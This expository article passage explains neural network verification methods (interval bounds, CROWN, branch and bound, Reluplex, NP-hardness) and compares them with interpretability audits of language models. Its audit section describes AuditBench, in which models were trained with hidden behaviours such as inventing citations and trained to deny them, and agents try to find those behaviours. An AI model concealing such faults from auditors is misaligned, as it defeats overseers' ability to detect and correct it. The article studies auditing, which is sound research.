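# What neural network verification shows about the cost of interpretability audits as models grow

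## What verifiers and interpretability auditors try to establish

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science in which researchers try to prove that a neural network behaves as specified on every input in a stated range. Interpretability is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Verification grew out of earlier work on proving that ordinary programs are correct. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces that work to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Researchers in both fields now want to examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the resources required are a large part of the difficulty.

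### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns one score per label, such as "dog" or "zebra", and the label with the highest score is its answer. Between input and output lie layers of small units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by constants, adds up the products and one further constant, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

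$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero and is "off"; if it is positive, the neuron outputs it unchanged and is "on". A whole layer computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ a table of weights and $b$ a list of offsets. The entries of $W$ and $b$ across all layers are the network's parameters, which training adjusts and which stay fixed afterwards. A forward pass computes the network's output for one input, layer by layer.

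Language models are mostly transformers, a design that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a series of additions to that vector, which they call the residual stream. Each block of the model makes two additions:

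$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{\text{heads } h} \mathrm{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{tokens so far})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of the layered kind described above that processes each token separately. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, so writing an answer takes one forward pass per token.

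The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the 25th layer of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. This mismatch is one reason a model's activations are so hard to interpret.

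### The verification problem

A verifier takes a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a condition $P$ on the output, and tries to settle whether

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad P(f(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

The set $X$ is the input region, and the whole statement is a property. For a network that recognises cats, verifiers try to prove properties that any decent cat recogniser should have. These are narrower than "recognises cats correctly", which nobody can write down as mathematics. Albarghouthi points out that if people could, there would be little reason to train a network for the job.

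The standard case is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the answer. For an image $c$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, the region $X$ contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of $c$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $P$ requires that the network give $x$ the same label as $c$. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Testing cannot cover every image in such a region. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only its lowest or highest permitted value, there would be about $10^{236}$ images to test.

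Other properties are specific to the network's task. In a much-studied example, a network helps an aircraft avoid collisions by scoring each manoeuvre and recommending the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the network's own aircraft is fast. For text, the region might contain every version of a film review with some words swapped for synonyms, and the condition might be that the network still classes the review as positive.

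An input in $X$ for which $P$ fails is a counterexample. Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, and the rules of the field's annual competition reflect this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. On each instance, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such quick test for a proof, so when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to support its answer with a counterexample. The penalty for wrong answers is heavy because a verifier has to be sound, meaning that it never declares a property proved when it is false.

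A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Albarghouthi is among those who think choosing what to prove is harder than proving it. Johnson (2025), in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, says the field has made significant progress over a decade, including on larger networks, but still treats its usefulness as an open question.

### Features, circuits and replacement networks

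Verification properties concern a network's inputs and outputs, and don't specify the computation in between, which is what interpretability studies. Studying that computation neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that reacts to both Japanese city names and gene names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

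Researchers therefore look for features, directions in the space of internal activations to which a person can attach a meaning. The word is looser than it sounds, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the field has no settled definition of it. In practice a feature is often whatever a sparse autoencoder finds. This is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

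$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises large or numerous activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Each entry of $z$ is one feature's activation, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction.

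A transcoder has the same equations and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, so its training loss is

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. A sparse autoencoder redescribes a state of the model, whereas a transcoder stands in for a step of its computation. It is usually far wider than the layer's input: the transcoders that *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses for the Qwen-3 family of language models have 163,840 features each.

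Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) did this for 50 random transcoder features from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, mixed with 50 from a sparse autoencoder so that they could not tell which was which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others. The sample is small and they judged the features themselves, but the result suggests that most such features are readable to some degree.

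A circuit is a sparse subgraph of the model's computation, a few components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. In an essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, and this together with "capital" leads to "Austin". To trace circuits like this, researchers often build a replacement network by swapping each MLP for its transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds an "error node" to the circuit graph for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

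Transcoders also permit a kind of statement that comes close to the verifier's "for every $x$". Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one, on the same token, is a product:

$$\underbrace{z_{\text{earlier}}(x)}_{\text{changes with the input}} \times \underbrace{\left(d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot e_{\text{later}}\right)}_{\text{the same for all inputs}}$$

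Here $d$ is the direction the earlier feature writes and $e$ is the direction the later feature responds to. Their dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it describes the connection for every input. But it describes the transcoders, and applies to the model only as far as they are faithful to it. Dunefsky and colleagues measure faithfulness by replacing the layer with a transcoder and recording how much the model's average prediction error rises over a large set of texts. A transcoder can do well on that average and still be badly wrong on a particular prompt, and a verifier has to rule out such errors.

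### Three claims an audit can make

A model-level audit is meant to support a claim about a whole model's behaviour, as opposed to one feature or one prompt. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, hopes for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Companies already publish conclusions this broad. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". But in its original review of a later Anthropic report's argument about the risks of automated research, METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found the conclusion inadequately supported.

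The standard for an adequate audit depends on which claim the audit makes, and at least three claims are possible. One language model can illustrate them all. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, and was further trained not to admit it. Suppose an auditor has a version that invents citations, counts as a fault any answer citing a work absent from a fixed catalogue, and switches off random sampling so that each prompt has a single answer.

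**An existence claim** is a claim that a model has a fault, for example that some prompt makes it reply with an invented citation. One such prompt proves the claim, because anyone can rerun it and check whether the cited work exists. The hard part is finding the prompt. In AuditBench, an investigator agent, itself a language model, chatted with each target model and then had to name ten candidate behaviours. With chat alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the most successful extra tool, in which a helper model wrote varied fragments of text for the target to continue. Tools that look inside the model helped with some targets, but sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of target. Every target had a behaviour to find and the agent had to guess regardless, so these percentages measure how often a search finds a fault that exists. An auditor cannot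 use them to treat a failed search as proof that a model has no faults.

**A region claim** is a claim that no input in a given region causes a fault, which makes it the same as a verification property. For example, an auditor might take a 20-word question about a medicine, with five acceptable synonyms for each word, and claim that no rewording produces an invented citation. If the region allows at most three substitutions, it holds 147,351 prompts, and the auditor can run them all. If any number of words may change, it holds about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$, and the auditor needs an argument that covers many prompts at a time. That argument could be a verifier's proof. It could also be an account of every route by which the model can come to write a citation, provided that someone also showed the account to be complete over the region.

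The most ambitious hopes for interpretability are region claims that cover an enormous region. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wants to be able to assert that "a model will never lie", and notes that machine learning normally considers averages over a distribution rather than worst cases. He tentatively suggests finding a complete set of features, which would give an auditor a finite set to examine, but he calls the idea highly speculative. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how his team at Google DeepMind stopped pursuing complete understanding in favor of work that they can test on today's models.

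**A rate claim** is that faults occur less often than some threshold $p$, for example that fewer than one in 10,000 user questions draws an invented citation. An auditor can test this to a chosen level of confidence with a random sample. If the true rate were one in 10,000 or more, a sample of about 30,000 independently drawn questions would contain no faults less than 5% of the time, so finding none supports the claim at 95% confidence. The claim holds only for the stream of questions that was sampled, and it no longer applies if users start asking different questions or someone searches for prompts that fail. A rate claim and an existence claim can both be true of the same model, because a fault can exist and still be rare.

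### How cost might grow with size

The number of samples needed to establish a rate claim depends on $p$ and the confidence required, and a larger model only increases the compute needed for each run. An existence claim also takes more compute per run on a larger model, but the number of attempts depends on how well hidden the fault is. The AuditBench targets show how much this can vary among models of the same size. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It brought only modest gains on models that had learned from demonstrations, and these gains largely disappeared when the models were trained more strongly not to confess.

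The work needed to check a claim is hardest to estimate when the claim covers a region of inputs. Once the region is too big to enumerate, a verifier has to reason about all its inputs together, and counting forward passes no longer measures the work. Verification has a public record of how much work this takes, which interpretability lacks. The verification competition has run every year since 2020. In the 2026 edition, the organisers ran every tool themselves on machines of equal cost, with time limits totalling at most six hours per benchmark. AuditBench is also a careful measurement, but it measures success, mainly on versions of one model, and was not designed to track how the work grows with model size.

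How does the work needed to establish each kind of claim grow with model size, and how much can one field learn from the other's record? If verifiers struggle with large networks because of a property of the networks, such as the number of interacting nonlinear units, then auditors trying to establish a region claim should expect the same difficulty. If the difficulty comes from the verifiers' own techniques, or if existence and rate claims are enough for auditors, the record is a much weaker guide. Interpretability could also help verification, since a good account of which parts of a network matter for a behaviour might leave a verifier with less to check.

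## Complete and incomplete verification

A network small enough to check by hand can show how verifiers prove region claims and why the work can grow so fast. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, two ReLU neurons, $p$ and $q$, and one output, $y$:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad y = p + q .$$

The input region contains every $a$ and $b$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the property to prove is that $y$ is at most 2.5.

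The property is true. If both neurons are on, then $y = (a+b) + (a-b) = 2a$. If only one is on, $y$ equals $a+b$ or $a-b$, and if both are off it is 0. In every case $y$ is at most 2, and the network reaches this true maximum at $a=1$, $b=0$, for example. This proof covers every combination of on and off neurons. Two neurons have only four combinations, but 300 have about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so verifiers need ways to handle many combinations at once.

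### What the two words mean

A verifier returns "proved", a counterexample or "unknown". For a network $f$, an input region $X$ and a condition $P$, soundness means that

$$\text{the answer is "proved"} \;\Rightarrow\; P(f(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X .$$

Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. But a program that returns "proved" after testing a million random inputs is unsound, even if it is nearly always right.

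A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always stops with either "proved" or a genuine counterexample. On a hard instance, it may run for longer than anyone is willing to wait. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but on some instances it returns "unknown" however long it is allowed to run. Albarghouthi calls incomplete methods "approximate verification".

Most verifiers reduce the property to a question about one number. For an image classifier, this is usually the margin between the correct label's score and a rival's, which has to stay positive. In the example, the number is $y$. An incomplete verifier computes a limit that $y$ cannot exceed. If the limit is 2.5 or lower, the property is proved. If it is 3, the result is inconclusive, because $y$ might reach 3 or the limit might be loose.

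The terms "SAT" and "UNSAT" can mislead newcomers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers in practice search for a violation. "SAT" (satisfiable) therefore means the search found a counterexample, and "UNSAT" means the property holds.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest incomplete method, interval bound propagation, computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$. Let $W^+$ be the table of weights with the negative entries set to zero, and $W^-$ the table with the positive entries set to zero. The layer's outputs then lie between

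$$W^+ l + W^- u + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad W^+ u + W^- l + b .$$

A positive weight's contribution is largest when its input is largest, and a negative weight's when its input is smallest, which is why $l$ and $u$ swap for negative weights. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method passes an interval through it by applying the ReLU to both ends.

In the example, $a+b$ and $a-b$ both lie between $-2$ and $2$, so $p$ and $q$ both lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the answer is "unknown".

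The method treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on $b$. The first can reach $p = 2$ only when $b = 1$, and the second can reach $q = 2$ only when $b = -1$, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. This problem occurs even without a ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate it with the same two sums. The expression $(a+b)+(a-b)$ equals $2a$, which lies between $-2$ and $2$, but interval arithmetic gives $-4$ to $4$.

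### Linear relaxation

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that keeps the connection between a network's inputs and output by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. Because ReLUs are not linear, CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines.

Let a neuron's input $z$ lie between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is on throughout the region and its output is exactly $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is off throughout and its output is exactly 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN uses

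$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at $z=l$ to $u$ at $z=u$, and the graph lies below it in between. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. This is a relaxation because the region between the lines contains every value the neuron can produce and some it can't.

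CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To find an upper limit, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This leaves a linear formula in that layer's inputs, which are weighted sums of the neurons one layer earlier. CROWN repeats this step until only the network's own inputs remain. Setting each input with a positive coefficient to its highest value and each of the others to its lowest then maximises the formula over a box.

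In the example, $l=-2$ and $u=2$ for both neurons, so the upper line is $z/2 + 1$ and

$$y \;\le\; \left(\frac{a+b}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\frac{a-b}{2} + 1\right) = a + 2 \;\le\; 3 .$$

This time $b$ cancels and the limit falls from 4 to 3, but the answer is still "unknown". The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At $a=1$, $b=0$, each neuron receives 1 and outputs 1, but its upper line permits 1.5, so the relaxation permits a total of 3 where the network produces 2.

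CROWN needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It finds them by treating each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output, starting with the earliest layer. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the work grows as $m^2n^3$ for a network of $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each, so doubling the width takes about eight times the work. This growth is steep but far from exponential. CROWN also works for any other activation function that a pair of lines can enclose, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the lines for several smooth ones.

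### Optimised slopes

The slope of the lower line is a free choice. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This suits each neuron alone but can give a loose bound on the output. In the example, the rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives the lower limit $y \ge (a+b)+(a-b) = 2a \ge -2$. But $y$ can't be negative, because it is a sum of two ReLUs. Setting both slopes to 0 gives the correct limit of 0, and so does even interval propagation.

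*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, now known as alpha-CROWN, that chooses the slopes automatically. It calculates how the final bound changes with each slope, adjusts all the slopes slightly to tighten the bound, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result remains valid even if poor optimisation leaves it loose.

The benefit is larger in deep networks, because better slopes in early layers also narrow the range from $l$ to $u$ for later neurons, which brings the upper lines closer to the ReLUs. Earlier complete verifiers mostly computed their bounds by linear programming, which maximises a linear formula under linear constraints and has to take each $l$ and $u$ as fixed. Xu and colleagues found that optimised slopes could therefore give tighter bounds than linear programming. On graphics processors, optimised slopes are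 also much faster to compute.

None of this improves the upper limit of 3 in the example. Both neurons have positive weights, so the limit depends only on their upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. No convex relaxation that treats each of these neurons separately can give a lower one.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the region into the part where that neuron is on and the part where it is off. The neuron is linear within each part, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier bounds each part separately and keeps splitting any that are still unsettled.

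The whole search for the example looks like this:

| Case | Upper limit on $y$ | Its largest value | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | $a + 2$ | 3 | Split $p$ |
| $p$ off | $(a-b)/2 + 1$ | 2 | Settled |
| $p$ on | $(a+b) + (a-b)/2 + 1$ | 3 | Split $q$ |
| $p$ on, $q$ off | $a + b$ | 2 | Settled |
| $p$ on, $q$ on | $2a$ | 2 | Settled |

The cases form a tree whose three leaves are those the verifier settled without splitting further. The leaves cover the whole region, and the upper bound in each is at most 2, so the property is proved. The verifier saved a little work by never splitting $q$ in the part where $p$ is off.

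The distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers depends partly on how long the search runs. Stopping the search early still gives a sound limit, which is the largest of the limits for the cases open or settled at that point. After the split on $p$ alone, that limit is 3. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deliberately stopped their complete verifier early and obtained better results than several strong incomplete verifiers.

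The choice of which neuron to split strongly affects the size of the tree. Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties of one small image classifier, using the same bounding method with two rules for choosing splits. The search averaged about 510,000 branches when they chose splits using a quick estimate of each one's benefit, and about 208,000 when they also tried out the most promising candidates before committing to one.

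### Split constraints

A split also restricts the inputs. The neuron $p$ is off only where $a+b \le 0$, so every input with $a+b > 0$ drops out of that case. The table makes no use of this restriction, and in this example it would not have helped, but ignoring it can make bounds much too loose. Suppose that in the case where $p$ is off, a verifier needs an upper limit on $2a+b$. Over the full square the limit is 3, at $a=b=1$, a point that does not belong to the case. Beta-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, brings the restriction in through a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Since $a+b$ is never positive in this case, $-\beta(a+b)$ is never negative, and adding it cannot make an upper limit invalid:

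$$2a + b \;\le\; 2a + b - \beta(a+b) .$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is $a$, and the limit drops from 3 to the exact value, 1. The program adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes, and any non-negative multipliers give a sound limit.

Completeness depends on these restrictions. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds alone can fail to reach an answer even after splitting every neuron, because it does not detect combinations of neuron states that no input can produce. A third neuron in the example could be $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b-1)$, which is on only where $a+b < -1$. The neurons $p$ and $r$ can never be on together, but a method that ignores the restrictions still computes a limit for that empty case. If the limit is too high and no neurons are left to split, the search cannot reach an answer. Xu and colleagues ran a linear program in such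 cases as a last resort.

Multipliers do the job without one. With $p$ and $r$ both on, the restrictions are $a+b \ge 0$ and $-a-b-1 \ge 0$. Multiplying both by $\beta$ and adding them to any upper limit changes it by

$$\beta(a+b) + \beta(-a-b-1) = -\beta .$$

Since $\beta$ can be arbitrarily large, the limit falls below any threshold and the case is resolved. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete.

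A verifier can also store each combination that a search rules out and reuse it for later, narrower questions about the same network. This works because if $p$ and $r$ cannot both be on anywhere in a region, they cannot both be on in a smaller part of it. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this method to answer sequences of related questions up to 1.9 times faster.

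### Many copies of the same network

Suppose a larger network adds up the outputs of $n$ copies of the original two-neuron network, each with its own inputs $a_i$ and $b_i$. The true maximum of the total is $2n$. To keep the same margin as before, the property to prove is that the total is at most $2n + 0.5$.

The limit for the total is the sum of the limits for the copies. From the table, a copy contributes 2 once the verifier has reached one of its three leaves, and 3 until then. If even one copy is unresolved, the sum is at least $2(n-1) + 3 = 2n+1$, which is above the permitted total. The verifier therefore cannot settle a case until it has resolved every copy in it. Each copy can be resolved in three ways, and the tree needs a leaf for every combination:

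$$\underbrace{3 \times 3 \times \cdots \times 3}_{n \text{ copies}} = 3^n \text{ leaves.}$$

Ten copies, with 20 ReLUs between them, need 59,049 leaves, and twenty copies, with 40 ReLUs, need about 3.5 billion. Trying every combination of on and off would take $4^n$ cases for $n$ copies, or about a million for ten. The bounds therefore save work, but the growth is still exponential.

Two properties of the same network can take very different amounts of computation to verify, because the margin between the permitted total and the true maximum matters as much as the network's size. If the permitted total for ten copies is 30, CROWN proves the property with no splits. If it is 25, the verifier can leave five copies unresolved in every case, so 243 leaves are enough. A permitted total of 20.5 requires all 59,049 leaves only because it is so close to the true maximum of 20.

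The difficulty also comes from the method, not the network. The search above does not check whether the copies are independent, but anyone who knows they are can bound each one separately, using three leaves per copy, or 30 for ten copies.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) achieves completeness differently, by extending the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. The simplex method gives every variable a trial value and repeatedly repairs values that break a constraint. Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function relating them.

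The worked example in the Reluplex paper has one input $x$, hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and an output that adds the two. Reluplex must determine whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which requires $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to equal 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which sets $x$ to 0.5. The other neuron's input becomes $-0.5$, which agrees with its output of 0. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any neuron. It splits a neuron only after repairing it several times, five in the paper's experiments.

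Reluplex also derives tighter limits as it runs, including by working backwards from the output. This can settle the two-neuron example with no splits. Suppose $y$ were above 2.5. Since neither $p$ nor $q$ can exceed 2, both would have to be above 0.5, so both would be on. But then $y = 2a$, which is at most 2, a contradiction. With two copies and a permitted total of 4.5, the same argument fails at its first step. The limits allow any three of the four neurons to supply up to 6, which is already above 4.5, so they don't force the fourth to be on.

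Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance network, each with 300 ReLUs. One property they tested limits the score for doing nothing when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ combinations. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the limits enough to fix all the others.

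They also ran eight simple queries on two of these networks through Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver. Reluplex solved all eight, while Gurobi solved three quickly and timed out on the other five. They found from Gurobi's logs that it failed whenever it had to split cases.

Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but the proof does not fully apply to their program. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It includes checks to keep the rounding errors small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

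### Why verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also argued that finding a violation is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each, such as

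$$(X_0 \text{ or } X_1 \text{ or } X_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } X_0 \text{ or } X_1 \text{ or not } X_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } X_1 \text{ or } X_2 \text{ or } X_3).$$

Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not $X$" becomes $1 - x$. A single ReLU can represent a clause with terms $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t_1 - t_2 - t_3).$$

This equals 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The network's output is the sum of the clause values, so here it can reach 3 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Setting $X_1$ and $X_2$ to true satisfies it. A verifier that could quickly tell whether such networks can reach their target could quickly solve any 3-SAT problem.

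One difficulty is that inputs can take values between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every formula appears satisfied. Katz and colleagues added extra neurons to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these neurons let every value between 0 and 1 through. They repaired the proof with the expression

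$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac12 - x\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12 ,$$

which is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Requiring it to be zero for every input forces each one to be true or false.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed the violating input as the certificate, without showing that it could always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a violation exists with that pattern. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. If a verifier has shown that all but $k$ neurons are stable, it has at most $2^k$ linear programs to solve.

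### What the worst case leaves open

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no complete verifier can guarantee an answer in polynomial time for every ReLU network. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and offsets all come from a set of three values.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) suggests that verification can be hard even without perfectly aligned weights. When random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and offset, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The proof starts from formulas that are either fully satisfiable or leave at least a tenth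 of their clauses false under every assignment. The difference in network output between these two kinds of formula grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to the number of clauses, but at a lower rate, so it almost never changes the right answer.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible method in terms of how running time grows with the number of inputs. The paper concludes that practical verifiers need heuristics, special architectures or training methods that make networks easier to check.

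All these theorems concern the hardest networks in a class, which the proofs construct. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorems also apply only to complete verifiers. CROWN is incomplete and runs in polynomial time on any network because it can return "unknown". Only measurement can show how often trained networks of a given size resemble the hard cases. The collision-avoidance networks were much easier to verify than the worst case, but they had only 300 ReLUs and five inputs.

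### Finding a counterexample and ruling one out

In the twenty-copy network, refuting a false bound can take far less computation than proving a true one. The claim that the total never exceeds 39.5 is refuted by one forward pass with every $a_i$ set to 1, which gives a total of 40. Raising the bound by 1, to 40.5, makes the claim true, but the branch-and-bound search above needs about 3.5 billion leaves to prove it.

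Disproving a property can take less search than proving it. Elsaleh and colleagues describe how a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one violating input, ignoring every branch it has not visited, whereas a proof has to close every branch. Choosing branches well may therefore lead the verifier to a violation early if the property is false, but only makes the tree smaller if the property is true.

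Finding a counterexample can still take a lot of computation. In the collision-avoidance tests, Katz and colleagues checked whether the networks ever rated doing nothing as the worst option when the other aircraft was far away. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 networks after about 8,000 splits each on average, and it needed 88,000 to prove that one other network never did this. But a counterexample to a different property took almost 117,000 splits. In one set of 42 networks, proving that a network never recommends doing nothing when another aircraft is directly ahead took only about 1,200 splits on average.

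Counterexamples and proofs differ more sharply in how hard they are to check. A counterexample is easy to check, however long the search took. The natural record of a branch-and-bound proof is its whole tree, and checking it means recomputing the bound at every leaf. Some properties have much shorter proofs, as the independent copies do. But if every true property of every ReLU network had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ.

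## Why bounds loosen in deeper and wider networks

A branch-and-bound search has to settle more cases when its bounds are looser, and bounds tend to loosen as networks grow. A verifier computes each layer's bounds from those of the layers before it, so any slack it introduces early carries forward and usually grows.

### How interval widths multiply

Interval bound propagation loosens fastest. If the inputs to a layer have intervals of widths $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$, the interval for the sum that neuron $i$ receives has width

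$$\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,\Delta_j .$$

The absolute values remove every minus sign, so changes that would cancel in the network add up in the bound. A ReLU never widens an interval, but it does not restore the lost cancellation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the interval widths grow like $\rho^k$ over $k$ layers, where $\rho$ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the table of absolute weights.

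A small case shows how much of this growth can be spurious. Take two inputs $a$ and $b$ between $-1$ and $1$, leave out the ReLUs, and let every layer compute

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2} .$$

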